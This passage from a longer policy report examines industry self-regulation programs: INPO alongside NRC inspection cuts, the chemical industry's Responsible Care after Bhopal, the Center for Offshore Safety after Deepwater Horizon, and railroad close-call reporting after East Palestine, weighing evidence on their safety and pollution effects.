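For most of its history, INPO has complemented the law. The NRC continued to write rules, inspect plants and issue fines, while INPO pressed companies to do better than the rules required. William Reilly, co-chair of the Oil Spill Commission, said INPO was "not a substitute" for government regulation. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

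Training was an exception, because INPO's accreditation program took the place of a regulation from 1985 to 1993. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training for nuclear plant staff. The NRC responded in 1985 with a policy statement that endorsed INPO's program and imposed no binding requirements. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the statement did not satisfy the law, and the NRC issued a rule in 1993. The rule made the program a complement to regulation again, because plants could use INPO accreditation to meet its requirements.

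Something similar may now be happening with inspections. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It will keep two resident inspectors at each plant. The NRC justifies the cuts by citing 25 years of improving performance, and Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture. Nilsen writes in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that the plan would allow more self-policing.

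The good record is a reasonable argument for removing inspections that seldom find anything. But companies achieved it under both INPO and a strict regulator, so it doesn't show how well INPO would do with a weaker one. The NRC also publishes its inspection reports and INPO does not, so with fewer NRC inspections the public will learn less about the condition of individual plants.

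## The chemical industry's Responsible Care program after Bhopal

On December 3, 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies later adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member of their main trade association had to follow. Until 2005, members did not need an outside auditor to confirm that they were following the codes. The program covered only part of the industry, but the government collected data on emissions and accidents from both members and non-members, so researchers can compare the two groups, which isn't possible for INPO.

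### Codes without outside checks

Bhopal alarmed companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) quotes Warren Anderson, then Union Carbide's chairman: "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Insurers became reluctant to cover any company that handled chemicals. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

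Canadian chemical producers started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the industry had versions in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched its version in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. One reason the association gave was to avoid costly government intervention (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*).

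The program had six codes, which covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health and safety, distribution, and the safe use of products. They listed more than 100 management practices, which specified the procedures companies should have but not the results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

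Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking an agreement. Executives could still pressure laggards at regional meetings, much as nuclear executives did.

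The codes also required companies to share information with the public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaign group tested this in 1992 by calling 192 members' plants and asking nine questions. Only 58 percent of the plants responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by experts from other companies. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

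### The laws that passed anyway

In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants must report to the inventory every year how much of each listed chemical they release. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to plan against accidental releases. In 1992 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, added a standard for managing hazardous processes.

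The 1986 act came before the American program, and the 1990 amendments came a year after companies had ratified it. Responsible Care therefore did not keep the industry free of new laws, though it might have weakened them or prevented later ones. The accident provisions of 1990 had something in common with the program, and *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash 2006) discusses the two together. It notes that Responsible Care requires managers to assess risks and write emergency plans but sets no level of safety that a plant must reach.

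### Whether members cut their emissions

King and Lenox used the inventory to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighting them by toxicity so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then calculated how much a typical plant of the same size and type would release, and tracked whether each company's plants improved or worsened against that benchmark.

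Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter version that controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that version could easily miss an effect because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis found evidence that members improved faster.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, and non-members cut theirs too. The industry improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the program. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have directed public attention toward companies outside it. The new laws could also have pushed those companies to improve.

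A more favorable explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully. Companies report their own figures to the inventory, so a careful company can appear to pollute more than a careless one. This would distort the comparison of trends if the program taught members to find and report more of their releases, but not if they were equally careful throughout.

Companies also chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems were the most likely to join, they might have improved slowly with or without the program. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the program's effect from that choice. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

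One method used to estimate Responsible Care's effect on emissions relies on the fact that when a company joins, all its plants become members' plants. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes joining more attractive. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant is included too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. If emissions there then differ from those at similar non-members' plants, the program is a plausible cause. The method fails if Dow also uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

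Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, compared with an average fall of 4 percent a year among all the plants in the sample. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of their paper, used 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a margin of error from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The evidence that the program failed to cut pollution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

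### How membership can shelter a poor performer

A voluntary program could make pollution worse if membership protects companies from pressure to improve. Suppose membership is worth 5 to any company because neighbors and regulators trust members more. Following the codes properly costs a clean company 2 and a dirty one 12. If auditors exclude companies that fall short, the clean company joins and gains 3, while the dirty one stays out because it would lose 7 by joining.

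Now suppose nobody checks, and the paperwork costs 1. The dirty company joins, changes nothing and gains 4. Economists call this adverse selection, because the program attracts the companies its honest members would want to keep out. The clean company can also gain 4 instead of 3 by neglecting the codes, which is called moral hazard. If outsiders realize that members are no better than other companies, membership loses its value even for the companies that followed the codes.

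King and Lenox found that in 1990 members polluted more than similar non-members. Larger, better-known companies and those most dependent on chemicals were also more likely to belong, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But most members had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, so they can't have joined to hide behind it. Later recruits did not pollute noticeably more than existing members. The data therefore fit moral hazard among existing members better than an influx of heavy polluters.

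The program seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King measured how other chemical companies' share prices changed after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. The loss was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the program began. Only about 4 percent of the observations came from before Bhopal, so the earliest figure is uncertain.

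Investors may also have taken comfort from the new laws. But the improvement came mostly after accidents at members' plants, which the laws don't obviously explain. Barnett and King think members had become better at explaining themselves to the public before and after an accident. Non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did, so this protection alone gave no company a reason to join. The improvement suggests that a program can calm fears about an industry without reducing its pollution.

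### Fewer accidents but not less pollution

An explosion at a member's plant is weak evidence about whether Responsible Care works, because members tend to own larger and more hazardous plants. Even a count of many accidents can mislead. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports that members had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants a year between 1988 and 2001, compared with 1.12 for non-members. A serious accident was one that killed someone or hospitalized at least three people.

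*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reached the opposite conclusion after adjusting for differences between plants. It estimated that Responsible Care membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. The study covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies.

Because companies chose whether to join, the researchers looked at how much of each company's pollution consisted of substances that air pollution law would soon force it to cut. Companies with a large share of these substances could join at little extra cost, because they would have to do much of what the pollution code asked anyway. The method assumes that the air rules did not themselves affect accidents. That is reasonable if a company complied by installing equipment that burns or absorbs gases on their way out of a plant, but less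 so if it rebuilt its production line.

The table shows what the main model implies for members' plants. Process accidents involve leaks, fires, explosions or high pressure. The second row also includes accidents in which inspectors found a breach of a safety standard related to the codes.

| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Estimate without the program | Estimate with the program |
|---|---|---|
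| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process and code-related accidents only | 6.70 | 0.95 |

Every accident in the second row also belongs in the first, so members can't have been otherwise going to have 6.70 accidents of one kind and only 4.31 in total. The model's estimates are evidently imprecise. Both effects were significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than usual, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. A simpler comparison, which matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That figure is more believable, although matching can't correct for differences that the data don't record.

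The accident and pollution results can both be right, because a plant can have fewer explosions while its routine emissions stay the same. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to what each improvement costs and saves a company. Managers can prevent many accidents by attending more closely to safety, which also reduces insurance and liability costs. Cutting emissions often means buying equipment or redesigning production, and a company may save nothing by reducing releases that are legal. A chief executive who has to sign an annual report could therefore have good reason to improve safety but not to cut pollution.

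The safety gains may not have lasted. Using a similar model for 1995 to 2010, Li and her colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the program helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. OSHA's 1992 standard applied to both members and non-members, which would have helped close the gap.

### Outside certification from 2005

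By 2002 the association was changing the program. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) carried its reply to the critical research, which was that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security program with outside verification. That June it also approved third-party certification for the whole program. Members needed certification from 2005, had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and must renew it every three years. King later said that his work with Lenox had helped bring about the reform, citing a federal report, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

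Researchers have not found the improvement expected from Responsible Care's third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

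Serious accidents are so rare that the accident study could have missed a modest benefit, but this is less of a problem for emissions, which plants report every year. A more likely explanation is that auditors certify a company's management system rather than its results, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting targets while choosing easy ones. King and Lenox had called for informed outsiders who could also impose penalties, as the nuclear regulator could for INPO. Certification brought in outside auditors, but the program still set no emissions limit for them to enforce.

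The latest figures come from the association itself, the American Chemistry Council. Its *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (July 2026) reported that members' rate of recordable injuries and illnesses had fallen by more than 26 percent since 2017. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) gives a 24 percent fall in the most serious class of process safety events, a measure closer to the danger that Bhopal exposed. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that hazardous air pollutants had fallen by only 6 percent.

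These improvements may well be real, but the association does not show how non-members' rates changed over the same period. It says members are three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole. That comparison does not adjust for company size or type of work, so it can't show that Responsible Care caused the difference.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed to rescind or limit the third-party audit requirements in its 2024 rule on preventing chemical accidents. According to the Office of Management and Budget's summary, the change would avoid duplication and unnecessary burdens. States opposed to it argue, in comments published by the California Attorney General, that companies' self-audits may not be enough to prevent accidents. The disappointing results of Responsible Care's certification are limited evidence against the federal audits, because the EPA can penalize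 a company that breaks its rules.

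## The Center for Offshore Safety after Deepwater Horizon

The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster wanted the oil industry to regulate its own safety as well as accept a stronger government regulator. It recommended a safety institute modeled on INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, and separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main lobby group. In March 2011, two months after the commission reported, API set up the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units. The center has helped make safety audits more consistent, but many companies have not joined, and its reports leave out most of the industry's recent deaths.

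### Why the commission wanted a separate body

API both writes technical standards and lobbies for oil companies. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Nieves-Zárate, 2023) reports that the commission thought the lobbying undermined the standards. Industry officials said API's safety standards fell short of the best industry practice. The government had copied many of these standards into its regulations, along with any weaknesses.

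Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report* quotes the commission's other main objection, that API, as a consensus organization, was "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution in the industry". A standard that needs broad agreement among oil companies probably won't demand much from the weakest of them.

API had also resisted compulsory safety management for almost two decades. When the government proposed it in 1991, API asked for time to write its own standard, which it published in 1993 as guidance. When the government tried again in 2006 and 2009, API replied that the industry had an admirable record, that flexible voluntary programs worked better, and that a detailed plan on paper would not guarantee better performance. The last point had some merit, since years after the plans became compulsory, auditors traced about half of the deficiencies they found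 to companies not consistently following their own written procedures.

API rejected the commission's criticism of the whole industry. Erik Milito, an API director, said a single accident should not cast doubt on everyone, and API pointed out that it was already developing a safety program for deepwater drilling (Safety+Health).

### What the center does

The center's board has up to 24 members, who represent oil producers, drilling contractors, service companies and trade associations. API approves the center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews its publications. The center at first admitted only companies working in deep water, but in 2015 it opened membership to any company working on the outer continental shelf.

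Much of the center's work is sharing advice. It publishes guidance on running a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), which a small company can adapt, and holds a yearly forum for companies, auditors and regulators. It also circulates anonymous one-page accounts of accidents and near misses, which crews can discuss before starting a similar job.

The center's most important job, accrediting the firms that audit operators' SEMS, comes from a government regulation. Every operator must have its SEMS audited by an outside firm, and since June 2015 that firm has needed accreditation from the center. BSEE, the offshore safety regulator until the 2026 merger, approved no other accrediting body. *Safety first, safety always* (Winter, 2022), an article by an API employee, reports that the center had accredited five firms by 2022.

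In the first round of audits, companies used such different methods and formats that BSEE could not judge how well many of their systems worked. In 2017 BSEE credited the center's accreditation program with making the second round more consistent. But auditors still worked through a checklist of required elements, and a review of the third round recommended that they focus more on risky operations and past incidents. An audit has to include only 15 percent of a company's production and well operations.

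The rules also do little to keep auditors independent of the companies that hire them. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, warned that the arrangement could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation" if BSEE did not check the audits itself. BSEE did enforce deadlines, and in November 2013 it ordered five operators to halt work because they had not submitted their audits. Nieves-Zárate found much less public evidence of how it responded to audits that arrived on time but revealed poor practice.

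The government had introduced compulsory safety management five months before the center opened, so the center did not prevent it. The center became part of how the government enforces the requirement, and BSEE wrote three of the center's audit standards into the regulations. Nieves-Zárate concludes that API had more influence over offshore regulation a decade after the disaster than before it.

### How it differs from the recommendation

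Others repeated the commission's advice. Hastings, Romney and colleagues (2012), in *Recommendations for Improved Oversight of Offshore Drilling*, reviewed about 40 regulatory programs for a Harvard Law School clinic. They urged the center to create strong penalties for companies that broke its rules and to stay independent of API's lobbyists. In 2016 the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* said an institute would have to be entirely separate from API and every company on the outer continental shelf should take part.

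The table compares these recommendations with what the National Academies found in their 2023 review.

| Recommended | Found in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Independent of API | Part of API, though on its technical side and not its lobbying side |
| All offshore companies take part | Companies can operate without joining; members produced about 60 percent of output |
| Modeled on the nuclear institute | No forum where top executives put pressure on one another |

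According to the National Academies, fear of lawsuits makes offshore companies reluctant to share information as openly as nuclear executives do at INPO's yearly meeting. The offshore industry is also more fragmented than the nuclear industry, with operators, drilling contractors and service companies belonging to competing associations.

The main argument for keeping the center inside API is that API already had offices and administrators, so the center could spend its money on safety. The center's annual fee had been significant, and membership fell from 20 companies in 2016 to 18 in 2021. That year the center stopped charging API members separately and cut the fee for others to $5,000. According to the National Academies, this brought in smaller companies, which take an active part in the center's committees.

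The figures give this defense some support. Members accounted for about 60 percent of the hours worked offshore in 2019 and 78 percent in 2024, though the share had begun to rise before the fee cut. Non-members can also use the center's guidance without taking on the obligations of membership. But low fees answer only the objection about cost. API is still a lobby group, and low fees can't bring in a company that doesn't want to share information about its accidents.

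The companies outside the center may also be the ones that most need it. In the third round of audits, operators in water deeper than 650 feet averaged 5 deficiencies, while those in shallower water averaged 11. Companies in shallower water tend to be smaller and have older equipment. Blowouts there are usually less dangerous because the wells have lost much of their pressure, but workers still face ordinary hazards such as failing equipment.

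### What the members' figures leave out

The center has collected incident reports from its members since 2013. Its most serious category includes any death, any loss of well control, five or more injuries in one event, at least $1 million in damage, or a spill of at least 10,000 gallons. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) criticizes the center's categories for mixing injuries to workers with failures that could lead to a disaster. A fall from a ladder and a leak of explosive gas can both kill someone, but only the leak helps much in estimating the chance of another Deepwater Horizon.

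A more useful measure is the share of critical maintenance, inspection and testing that companies finish on schedule, because it can reveal problems before an accident. Operators averaged 89 percent in 2021, and the lowest finished 72 percent. Companies report this figure themselves, and the center keeps their names confidential.

The center's director, Russell Holmes, wrote in 2025 that its shared accident reports were producing "measurable results". He cited a fourth consecutive annual decline in serious incidents in 2023 and a 51 percent fall in lifting incidents since 2020. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the center's earlier reports, which show the most serious incidents rising from 4 in 2019 to 14 in 2020. Lifting incidents were at a peak in 2020, so some of their fall would probably have happened anyway.

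The most detailed criticism comes from Elmer "Bud" Danenberger, a former official of the Minerals Management Service, on his website Bud's Offshore Energy. He credits the center with strengthening companies' safety systems and spreading good practice. But he calculates that its reports include only 3 of the 12 occupational deaths offshore between 2020 and 2024. Most of the missing deaths, including all five in 2022, occurred at companies that had not joined. One, in 2024, occurred during work for a member.

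Danenberger also points out that the center's non-members include Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, and Cox, the company with by far the most safety violations in 2024. The center counts an accident on a Transocean rig only if the rig is working for a member. Danenberger wants an independent body to collect the data, audit what companies submit and name those responsible for serious incidents. He also wants every operator to take part, and the regulator to require it if necessary.

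### SafeOCS and the missing reports from workers

The government's SafeOCS program avoids some of these problems. BSEE paid for it, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it and must by law keep companies' identities from the public and from BSEE. Companies can therefore report a near miss without handing evidence to the agency that might fine them. By 2022 the companies in its voluntary scheme also accounted for a much larger share of production than the center's members did.

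SafeOCS was still running in January 2026, when it published a study of the valves that shut off a well below the seabed in an emergency. It also receives compulsory reports of failures in blowout preventers and safety valves, but the statistics bureau estimated from inspection records and other sources that companies had failed to report almost 35 percent of safety valve failures in 2019 and more than 41 percent in 2020. If every company had to report, as Danenberger proposes, somebody would therefore still need to check the reports.

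SafeOCS still gets few reports directly from workers. A worker who opens the wrong valve and closes it in time may be the only person who knows about the mistake. SafeOCS can keep the worker's name secret, but it does not protect a worker whose error contributed to the incident. On a small crew, colleagues might easily guess who reported it.

American aviation has protections for airlines as well as for people who report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration has promised not to punish airlines on the basis of safety data they pool, as long as they actively look for hazards in it, and nearly all airlines take part. Offshore companies have no such promise, and mostly only the largest take part. Neither the center nor SafeOCS can create these protections itself, so the industry's data will probably remain weakest on the human errors behind many major accidents.

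### Deaths, injuries and losses of well control

The table uses BSEE's *Performance Data Table 2024* (2025). Later hours come from BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026), and the 2025 incidents come from BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics*. The table leaves out 2010, the year of the disaster, and three deaths from Covid in 2021.

| | 2011–2015 | 2016–2020 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
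| Deaths | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Deaths per 100 million hours worked | 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Losses of well control | 22 | 6 | 14 |
| Losses of well control per 10 million drilling hours | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Neither measure shows steady improvement. The death rate was lowest in the first five years after the disaster. But a few accidents can change these numbers a lot, and helicopter crashes in 2019 and 2022 killed six people in total. The recent record is better, with no deaths in 2023 or 2025.

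Losses of well control, in which fluid flows uncontained from a well or underground, are closer to what happened at Macondo, though most are far less serious. There were 14 between 2021 and 2023 and none in 2024 or 2025. This is encouraging, but two years are too few to establish a trend.

Injuries have fallen more clearly. In 2010 there were 0.45 injuries and illnesses serious enough to keep someone from their normal work for every 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 people). The rate was 0.30 in 2019 and 0.22 in 2025. Covid cases inflated the figures in between. But the injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. Investigators found that the companies involved in Deepwater Horizon had done very well at preventing ordinary injuries.

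The official figures also have gaps. One of BSEE's two sets of statistics lists three deaths in 2024, and the other lists one. Its incident page lists one death in 2022 because it omits four people killed when a helicopter crashed on a platform's landing deck. Reported fires rose from 84 in 2019 to 182 in 2025, but in 2019 BSEE told companies that soot, charring or a smell could count as evidence of a fire. In 2024, 64 percent of reported fires had no visible flame (BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025)).

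It is hard to credit the center with any of the improvement. It opened soon after safety management became compulsory, while BSEE and its predecessor were increasing the number of inspectors from 77 in 2010 to 135 in 2013. Companies have since removed more than half of the platforms in the Gulf, many of them old.

A comparison between members and non-members would be more informative. In 2023 the center's members reported no deaths and no well control incidents in the center's two most serious classes, while BSEE counted five losses of well control across the industry. Members worked 77 percent of the hours that year. If losses of well control were equally likely in every hour worked, the chance that non-members would have all five would be less than 1 in 1,000.

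Members may therefore have been safer, unless the center's classes exclude some of the events that BSEE counts. But the members include large companies that had safety programs long before the center existed. To separate the center's effect from that of those programs, researchers would need to compare how safety changed at companies after they joined with how it changed at similar companies that stayed out. The center's anonymous totals don't allow that comparison.

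## Railroad pledges after East Palestine and the Railway Safety Act

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Within about a month, every large freight railroad in the United States had promised to join a federal program for reporting near misses, and senators from both parties had introduced the Railway Safety Act. As of late August 2026, none had fully joined the program, and as of early December, Congress had still not passed the bill.

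### An overheated bearing and a chemical fire

Railroads place detectors beside the track to measure the temperature of wheel bearings on passing trains. Three detectors recorded a bearing on the East Palestine train getting steadily hotter, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's bill summary, *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026). Norfolk Southern's policy did not require the crew to stop until it was too late. The second reading was 103 degrees Fahrenheit above the air temperature, below the company's stopping threshold of 170. The third detector, almost 20 miles farther on, recorded 253.

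Thirty-eight cars derailed and a fire broke out, forcing residents within a mile to leave. Some of the cars carried vinyl chloride, a flammable gas used to make plastics. Emergency officials decided to release and burn it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, later judged that decision unnecessary. Cleanup crews removed more than 176,000 tons of contaminated soil and 44 million gallons of water, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025).

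Federal rules did not require railroads to use bearing detectors or to stop a train when a bearing reached a particular temperature. In 2015 the government set speed and braking rules for trains with large amounts of flammable liquid, such as crude oil. Those rules did not cover the East Palestine train because vinyl chloride counts as a gas.

### Hearings and promises

The Senate Commerce Committee questioned Norfolk Southern's chief executive at a hearing in March 2023. Its chair, the Democrat Maria Cantwell, also demanded documents from the railroads. The documents showed that Norfolk Southern recommended spending just 30 seconds inspecting one side of a railcar. The current bill would ban such time limits, so the committee's investigation has at least shaped the proposed law.

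That month the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, announced that the largest railroads would install about 1,000 more detectors, aiming for an average spacing of 15 miles on their main routes. The railroads would also stop any train with a bearing more than 170 degrees above the air temperature, and would train about 20,000 firefighters and other emergency workers that year.

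The promise to stop trains at 170 degrees added little, because Norfolk Southern already used that threshold and the second reading at East Palestine was well below it. Closer detector spacing might have helped by catching the bearing during the last 20 miles. The Senate committee's 2026 summary still gives the industry's average spacing as 25 miles. That figure may include minor routes or be out of date, so it doesn't prove that the railroads broke their promise on spacing.

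The other joint pledge was to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). According to Vantuono, in *AAR*, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg asked the seven largest freight railroads to join on February 27, and the AAR agreed for all seven on March 2. Two of them merged that April, leaving six.

### How close-call reporting works

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, pays for C3RS. Like SafeOCS, the offshore program, it is modeled on an aviation system. A worker who makes a mistake or sees something dangerous reports it to NASA rather than to the railroad or the FRA. NASA may call the worker for more detail. It then removes anything that would identify the worker and passes the report to a team at the railroad, usually managers, union members and an FRA inspector. The team looks for causes and proposes a remedy, but senior managers must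 approve anything expensive.

Workers who report their own minor rule violations and mistakes, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit, are protected from discipline. The protection does not apply if someone was hurt, hazardous material escaped or the worker deliberately broke the law, for example by drinking on the job, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*, an investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism.

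In 2016 an Amtrak train hit a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, at 99 miles per hour and killed two track workers. Amtrak belonged to C3RS, the federal program for confidential reporting of close calls, but its unions had temporarily withdrawn during a dispute over contracts and a new zero-tolerance safety policy. The NTSB found more than two dozen unsafe conditions and concluded that a program like C3RS could have prevented the crash. Nobody can know whether a worker would have reported one of those conditions in time, but the case shows that such a program needs cooperation from a railroad's unions as well as its managers.

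### The railroads' objections

The AAR asked for changes to C3RS in the same letter that promised to join it. FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting* reported the AAR's complaints that NASA's staff did not know enough about railroads to obtain useful details and that reports took at least 30 days to arrive. The AAR also wanted stronger confidentiality, faster sharing of lessons and a way to deal with employees who repeatedly misused the system to avoid discipline. Many railroads thought their own confidential hotlines worked better.

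Some of these complaints were fair. The FRA commissioned a review by researchers at the Transportation Department's Volpe Center. Their report, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), found that processing was slow and many reports lacked detail. Only about 50 to 60 percent of workers responded when NASA called with questions, partly because the calls came from an unfamiliar number. The researchers suggested fixes such as letting workers schedule the call.

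The dispute over discipline is harder to settle. Vince Verna, an official of the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), told the Howard Center that railroad representatives called C3RS a "get-out-of-jail-free" program, while he called it a "don't-shoot-the-messenger program". Jim Mathews, who leads the Rail Passengers Association, said the big railroads were wrong to believe that punishment was the key to safety, and cited half a century of aviation data as evidence.

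A few employees could abuse the protection, but if a railroad can identify those who report often, others may stop reporting. A company hotline, even if it is faster, has a similar weakness because workers have to trust the employer that could punish them.

### What became of the pledge

The FRA set up a working group of railroads, unions and officials to resolve the objections. In March 2025, two years after the pledge, members received an email saying that the group had "reached an impasse" and that more meetings would probably achieve nothing. The FRA disbanded the group. By that fall, BNSF and Norfolk Southern had started partial trials, but no large freight railroad had fully joined.

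Participation had not improved by August 24, 2026, when the Federal Railroad Administration last updated its list of members, *Participating Railroads*. Norfolk Southern's trial is the only entry from a large freight railroad, and BNSF is not listed. The list has 21 railroads, compared with the 23 that GAO counted in August 2022, before the accident. The two counts may use different rules, but the pledge clearly did not bring in many new members.

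Volpe researchers also studied a trial at one large freight railroad. They did not name the railroad, but the details fit Norfolk Southern's trial. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) reports that the trial covered engineers and conductors at three terminals. The railroad's safety department took an active part, but many employees had not heard of the program or did not trust it.

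Workers had little reason to think this safety initiative would last. The trial was planned for 12 months and later extended to about 18, and the railroad had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year. Training took place between jobs over two days, so anyone who was away missed it. Each terminal had its own team, and the teams did not share lessons. One team corrected some outdated terminology at its own terminal, although its members thought other terminals probably had the same problem.

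Norfolk Southern's trial includes the unions for engineers, conductors and dispatchers. It does not include the mechanics who inspect railcars, although they are the workers most likely to notice a worn bearing or a rushed inspection. Even a successful trial would therefore miss much of what went wrong before East Palestine.

### Whether C3RS reduces accidents

The FRA found that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20 percent at railroads after they joined C3RS, compared with 3 percent at other railroads over the same period. Supporters often quote the 20 percent figure as the program's effect. BLET quotes Verna citing different FRA figures, with an average improvement of 26.5 percent "at a 5% faster rate" than would otherwise have happened. It is unclear how the FRA calculated what would otherwise have happened.

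The 17-point gap between the first two figures would measure the program's effect only if both groups would have improved equally without it, which is unlikely because railroads choose whether to join. Most members are passenger lines or small freight railroads, and one is a historic site with steam trains. They have little in common with companies that run very long freight trains across half the country. Many passenger lines were also installing automatic braking systems during these years. Managers willing to give up some power to punish employees may also be improving safety in other ways.

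The timing of a decision to join can also make the program look more effective than it is. Suppose a railroad usually has 10 accidents per million train miles, but has 12 one year and joins C3RS in response. If the rate then returns to 10, it will have fallen by 17 percent even if the program does nothing.

The comparison could also understate the benefit. NASA publishes the reports without names, so railroads outside the program can learn from them, and any improvement at those railroads would narrow the gap.

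Multer and colleagues analyzed the FRA's accident data and drew more cautious conclusions than the program's supporters. Members had lower accident rates in some cases, but the difference was "not consistent over time", and the researchers could not use the data to separate the effects of C3RS from those of other safety measures. Most railroads also kept no formal record of whether their remedies had worked.

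The researchers obtained records of 232 remedies. About 44 percent were administrative, such as a new procedure, and 27 percent were symbolic, such as signs and other visual warnings. Only 16 percent were engineering changes. Cheap remedies can work, and one railroad developed useful training in which employees act out reported incidents. But a reminder notice is less dependable than a change to equipment, so the number of remedies is a poor measure of how much safer a railroad has become.

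C3RS probably helps railroads find problems they would otherwise miss, but nobody has reliably measured how many accidents it prevents. The 2023 pledge could have produced much better evidence if the big railroads had joined in stages, because researchers could have compared those already in the program with similar companies still waiting to join.

### What the bill would add

The table compares the railroads' joint promises with the main provisions in the Senate committee's summary of the 2026 bill.

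| Subject | Promise in 2023 | Bill in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing detectors | One every 15 miles on average, on main routes | The same average, with federal standards and fines |
| When to stop a train | At 170 degrees above the air temperature | The Transportation Department could make railroads stop trains |
| Near misses | Join C3RS | Not among the listed provisions |
| Railcar inspections | None | No time limits, and a thorough inspection at least every five years |
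| Crew size | None | Two people on the largest railroads' trains |
| Fines | None | Maximum rises from $100,000 to $10 million |

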